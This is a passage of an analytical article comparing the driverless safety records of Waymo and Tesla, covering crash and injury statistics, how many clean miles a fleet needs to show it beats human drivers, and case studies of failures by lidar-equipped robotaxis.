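Insurance claims also show an advantage for Waymo. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Property damage claims were 88% less frequent than for human drivers, and injury claims were 92% less frequent, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving recent models, which often have automatic braking, the reductions were still 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come only from having newer cars.

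A better objection is that many robotaxis are empty. An ordinary car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt, but nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Jang found that nobody was on board in 52% of driverless crashes. Among crashes of comparable severity, 28% of those involving automated cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When only automated cars with people inside were counted, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

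Empty seats affect the injury figures but not the airbag figures, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, so empty seats can't account for most of its advantage.

### Tesla's record

In October 2025, Tesla said its monitored robotaxis had driven about 250,000 miles in Austin. It started removing the safety monitors on January 22, 2026. On its July 2026 earnings call, it reported more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and "zero notable incidents", according to Compton (2026) in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. By the end of September, the total was nearly two million miles, according to Tesla's third-quarter results, reported by 苏 (2026) in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*.

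*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, goes through NHTSA's reports and lists 19 crashes with a monitor on board, two of which injured someone, and 24 without one. Of those 24 driverless crashes, three happened each month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Tesla can't have meant "reported to NHTSA" when it said "notable" on its July call, because its own reports include at least six driverless crashes that happened before the call.

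The newsletter's figures for driverless cars don't support its conclusion that the robotaxis have become less safe. Tesla's driverless cars had between six and nine crashes in their first 380,000 miles, or 16 to 24 per million miles. They had 15 to 18 in the next 1.6 million miles, or 9 to 11 per million. There were too few crashes to be sure that the rate fell, and late reports could still raise the September count, but there is no sign that the rate rose.

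Overall, Tesla reported about 12 driverless crashes per million miles. This isn't directly comparable to the human rate of 4.06, because most crashes that companies report are too minor for a person to call the police. Tesla's cars would match the human rate if about a third of their 24 crashes were serious enough to report to the police. In the IIHS sample the share was 22%, but NHTSA has since stopped requiring reports of the most minor incidents, so Tesla's share is probably higher. By this measure, the cars could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than human drivers.

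Injuries are a little more informative. Motorhead mentions one injury in a driverless crash and says the person went to hospital. This may be the crash in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, in which a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at 29 miles per hour in September and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. At the human rate that Waymo uses for Austin, two million miles would produce six or seven injury crashes. If Tesla really had only one, that is a result average human drivers would match or beat about 1% of the time, or about 10% of the time using Phoenix's lower human rate.

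So Tesla's cars may already injure fewer people than human drivers do. But the benchmark covers the streets where Waymo drives, at all hours, while Tesla operates in other areas and stops service before the most dangerous part of the night. At Waymo's injury rate, its cars would also have one or two injury crashes in two million miles, so these data can't show which company's cars have the lower injury rate.

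The camera software wasn't driving in some of the crashes. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Tesla had formally classified one as a remote-operator collision. Motorhead found five in which a remote employee was steering, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had already stopped or couldn't continue by itself. These crashes show the software getting stuck, but poor camera vision didn't cause the collisions. None of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox describes a remote employee driving.

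The Cybercab, the newest car, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Without knowing how many miles it drove, we can't tell from that number whether the car is good or terrible.

### How many miles are enough?

A clean record is weak evidence if the event is rare. Suppose serious crashes happen at random at a rate of *λ* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is

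e^(−*λn*)

The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving e^(−*λn*) = 0.05 gives *λn* = 3.0, so

*λ* ≤ 3/*n*

With *n* = 380,000, the bound is about eight serious crashes per million miles, or one every 127,000 miles. Even if Tesla's cars had had no serious crashes up to July, that record couldn't have shown that they would do better than this bound. Austin's human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or death about once every six million miles, so an average driver would have a 94% chance of covering 380,000 miles without one.

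The same formula gives the distance a fleet must cover without a single event to show that it beats human drivers:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury (Austin) | 3.25 | 0.9 million |
| Airbag deployed (Austin) | 2.32 | 1.3 million |
| Serious injury or death (Austin) | 0.17 | 18 million |
| Death (US average) | about 0.0125 | 240 million |

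Tesla has driven far enough to start comparing injuries, but only a ninth of the 18 million miles needed to compare serious injuries. Its fleet drove roughly 250,000 driverless miles a week in September, and Tesla says its mileage is growing by at least 10% a week. If that growth continued, the fleet would pass 18 million miles in about five months. A single serious crash would raise the distance needed to about 28 million miles.

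Tesla would need much longer to show that its cars are as safe as Waymo's. Waymo has had three serious crashes in 271 million miles. Tesla would have to drive about 271 million miles without a serious crash for the upper bound on its serious crash rate to fall to Waymo's rate.

### Tesla's supervised miles

Tesla's customers have driven 14 billion miles with Full Self-Driving, which would be more than enough for any row in the table. Motorhead says that Tesla uses this record to advertise nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. But the record is for a car and a human together, so it doesn't show how safe the car is on its own.

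The crash rate of self-driving software supervised by a person doesn't measure how safe either would be alone. Suppose the software alone would cause a major crash every 50,000 miles and the person at the wheel prevents 98% of them. Together they would crash once every 2.5 million miles, which looks excellent, but the software would crash 50 times as often without the person. The combined rate can also understate how safely the person would drive alone, because a bored supervisor may miss something that the same person would have noticed while driving.

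Tesla's miles also differ from Waymo's. By Motorhead's account, only 42% of the miles in Tesla's October report were off the highway, while Waymo's published comparison covers no freeways. Tesla owners choose when to switch the system on, and they can drive themselves when the road looks difficult. NHTSA also requires companies to report minor crashes involving driverless cars, but only more serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems.

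Motorhead counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's supervised driver-assistance systems from January to September 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Both highway and non-highway crashes had more than doubled in a year. Use of the software also grew a great deal, so the increase in crashes doesn't establish that the software became more dangerous.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate lidar

Even when Tesla has enough driverless miles for a comparison, its crash rate and Waymo's won't be enough to show how much lidar matters, because the companies differ in other ways too. Suppose Tesla's driverless cars have four times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's. Lidar might halve the number of crashes and the other differences halve it again, or lidar might make no difference and the other differences account for the whole gap.

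Lidar isn't the only difference between Waymo and Tesla. Waymo also has radar, more cameras, a software layer that checks its plans, and detailed maps. It says the maps help in poor visibility and on complicated roads. Waymo has carried the public without a driver since 2020, so it has had more than five years longer than Tesla to find and fix problems that appear only in driverless service. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit on Waymo's results.

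Other differences favor Tesla in the comparison. Its service covers parts of Texas, including Austin and Dallas, and the Austin service closes at 11 p.m. Waymo drives through the night, when crash rates are higher, and its benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. Tesla also began its driverless service with newer AI methods than Waymo had in 2020.

Waymo and Tesla publish different information. Waymo gives its driverless miles by city and lists the crashes behind each comparison, while Tesla gives a rounded total on its earnings calls. IIHS found that only Waymo's crash rate could be calculated for 2021 to 2024, because companies have to report crashes but not miles. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) concluded that the companies' safety claims have no common measure.

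The record of another camera-only company would help separate the effect of Tesla's sensors from that of its engineering. XPeng is the obvious candidate, but it has no published driverless crash record comparable to Waymo's, and the established Chinese robotaxi fleets use lidar. Tesla is therefore the only company whose driverless crashes and miles are much use for judging cameras alone.

Waymo's record is also a poor measure of lidar's largest advantage, which is at highway distances. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to report on them separately.

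### How cars with lidar fail

Failures of cars with lidar show more directly what the sensor can and can't do. Waymo has recalled its software several times, which usually means updating it across the fleet. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, had one of the worst driverless accidents so far, also with a lidar-equipped car.

| Failure | What went wrong | Likely kind of error |
|---|---|---|
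| Waymo, towed pickup, 2023 | predicted the wrong path for the pickup | recognition |
| Cruise, pedestrian, 2023 | pulled over with a pedestrian under the car | recognition, then decision |
| Waymo, utility pole, 2024 | underestimated the harm of hitting a pole | decision |
| Waymo, gates and chains, 2022–2024 | drove into thin or hanging barriers | sensing or recognition |
| Waymo, school buses, 2025 | passed buses that were showing stop signals | recognition or decision |
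| Waymo, flooded roads, 2026 | could drive into standing water | unclear |
| Waymo, child near a school, 2026 | child ran out from behind a parked vehicle | blocked view |

In December 2023, two Waymos in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across the lanes. The cars could measure the pickup's position accurately, but Waymo's software predicted that it would go where its wheels were pointing. Karpathy's example of a bicycle on the back of a car is the same kind of problem.

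In October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car, which braked but struck her. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. One of the cameras captured her legs, but the software didn't keep track of them. Better distance measurement would not have shown that the car should stay where it was.

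The clearest decision error was a crash in May 2024, when an empty Waymo pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole at eight miles per hour. Waymo told NHTSA that its software had given the pole too low a "damage score", so the car had detected the pole but treated hitting it as less harmful than it was. Its map had also left out the hard edge of the alley. Waymo corrected both problems.

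Collisions with gates and chains are harder to attribute to either sensing or software. Waymo's 2025 recall followed at least 16 low-speed collisions, none of which injured anyone. A lidar with points 0.2 degrees apart leaves seven-centimetre gaps at 20 metres, so a chain one centimetre thick can hang between two rows of points. A camera with pixels ten times closer together has one every seven millimetres at that distance and could detect the chain. If the lidar missed a chain this way, that would be a sensing failure, and the camera would be the better sensor. A closed gate is much larger and should return plenty of lidar points, so software was more likely at fault in the gate collisions.

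The school buses were large, yellow and easy to detect. In Atlanta, a Waymo stopped for one and then drove around it while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop sign was out. The car had already stopped for the bus, so its software probably failed to apply the rule that it had to keep waiting.

Flooded roads are difficult for every sensor, and neither lidar nor a camera can measure the depth of muddy water. But a careful driver can turn around without knowing the depth, so the failure could lie in sensing, recognition or the decision to continue.

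The Drive reported that a Waymo hit a child during school drop-off in Santa Monica. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked SUV and that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under six before the impact. Neither lidar nor a camera can see through an SUV, so only a lower speed near the school could have helped.

None of these failures clearly came from a misjudged distance. That supports Karpathy's claim that lidar leaves the harder part of driving unsolved. But the list can't show that lidar is useless. If lidar prevents crashes caused by misjudged distances, the crashes left in the records of cars that have it will mostly have other causes.

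Evidence of what lidar prevents has to come from cars without it. The Florida trailer crashes and NHTSA's reduced-visibility inquiry suggest that camera systems hit things a range sensor could have measured, although those cars were supervised and some had radar. Tesla's robotaxis may have similar trouble, and TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* reports one possible example. But Waymo's collision with a utility pole shows that a car can hit a post it has detected, so lidar might not have prevented the bollard crash.

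The failures also weaken one part of Waymo's case, because all three kinds of sensor feed the same planning software. When that software gave the pole too low a damage score, the result was a common-cause failure that another lidar would not have prevented.
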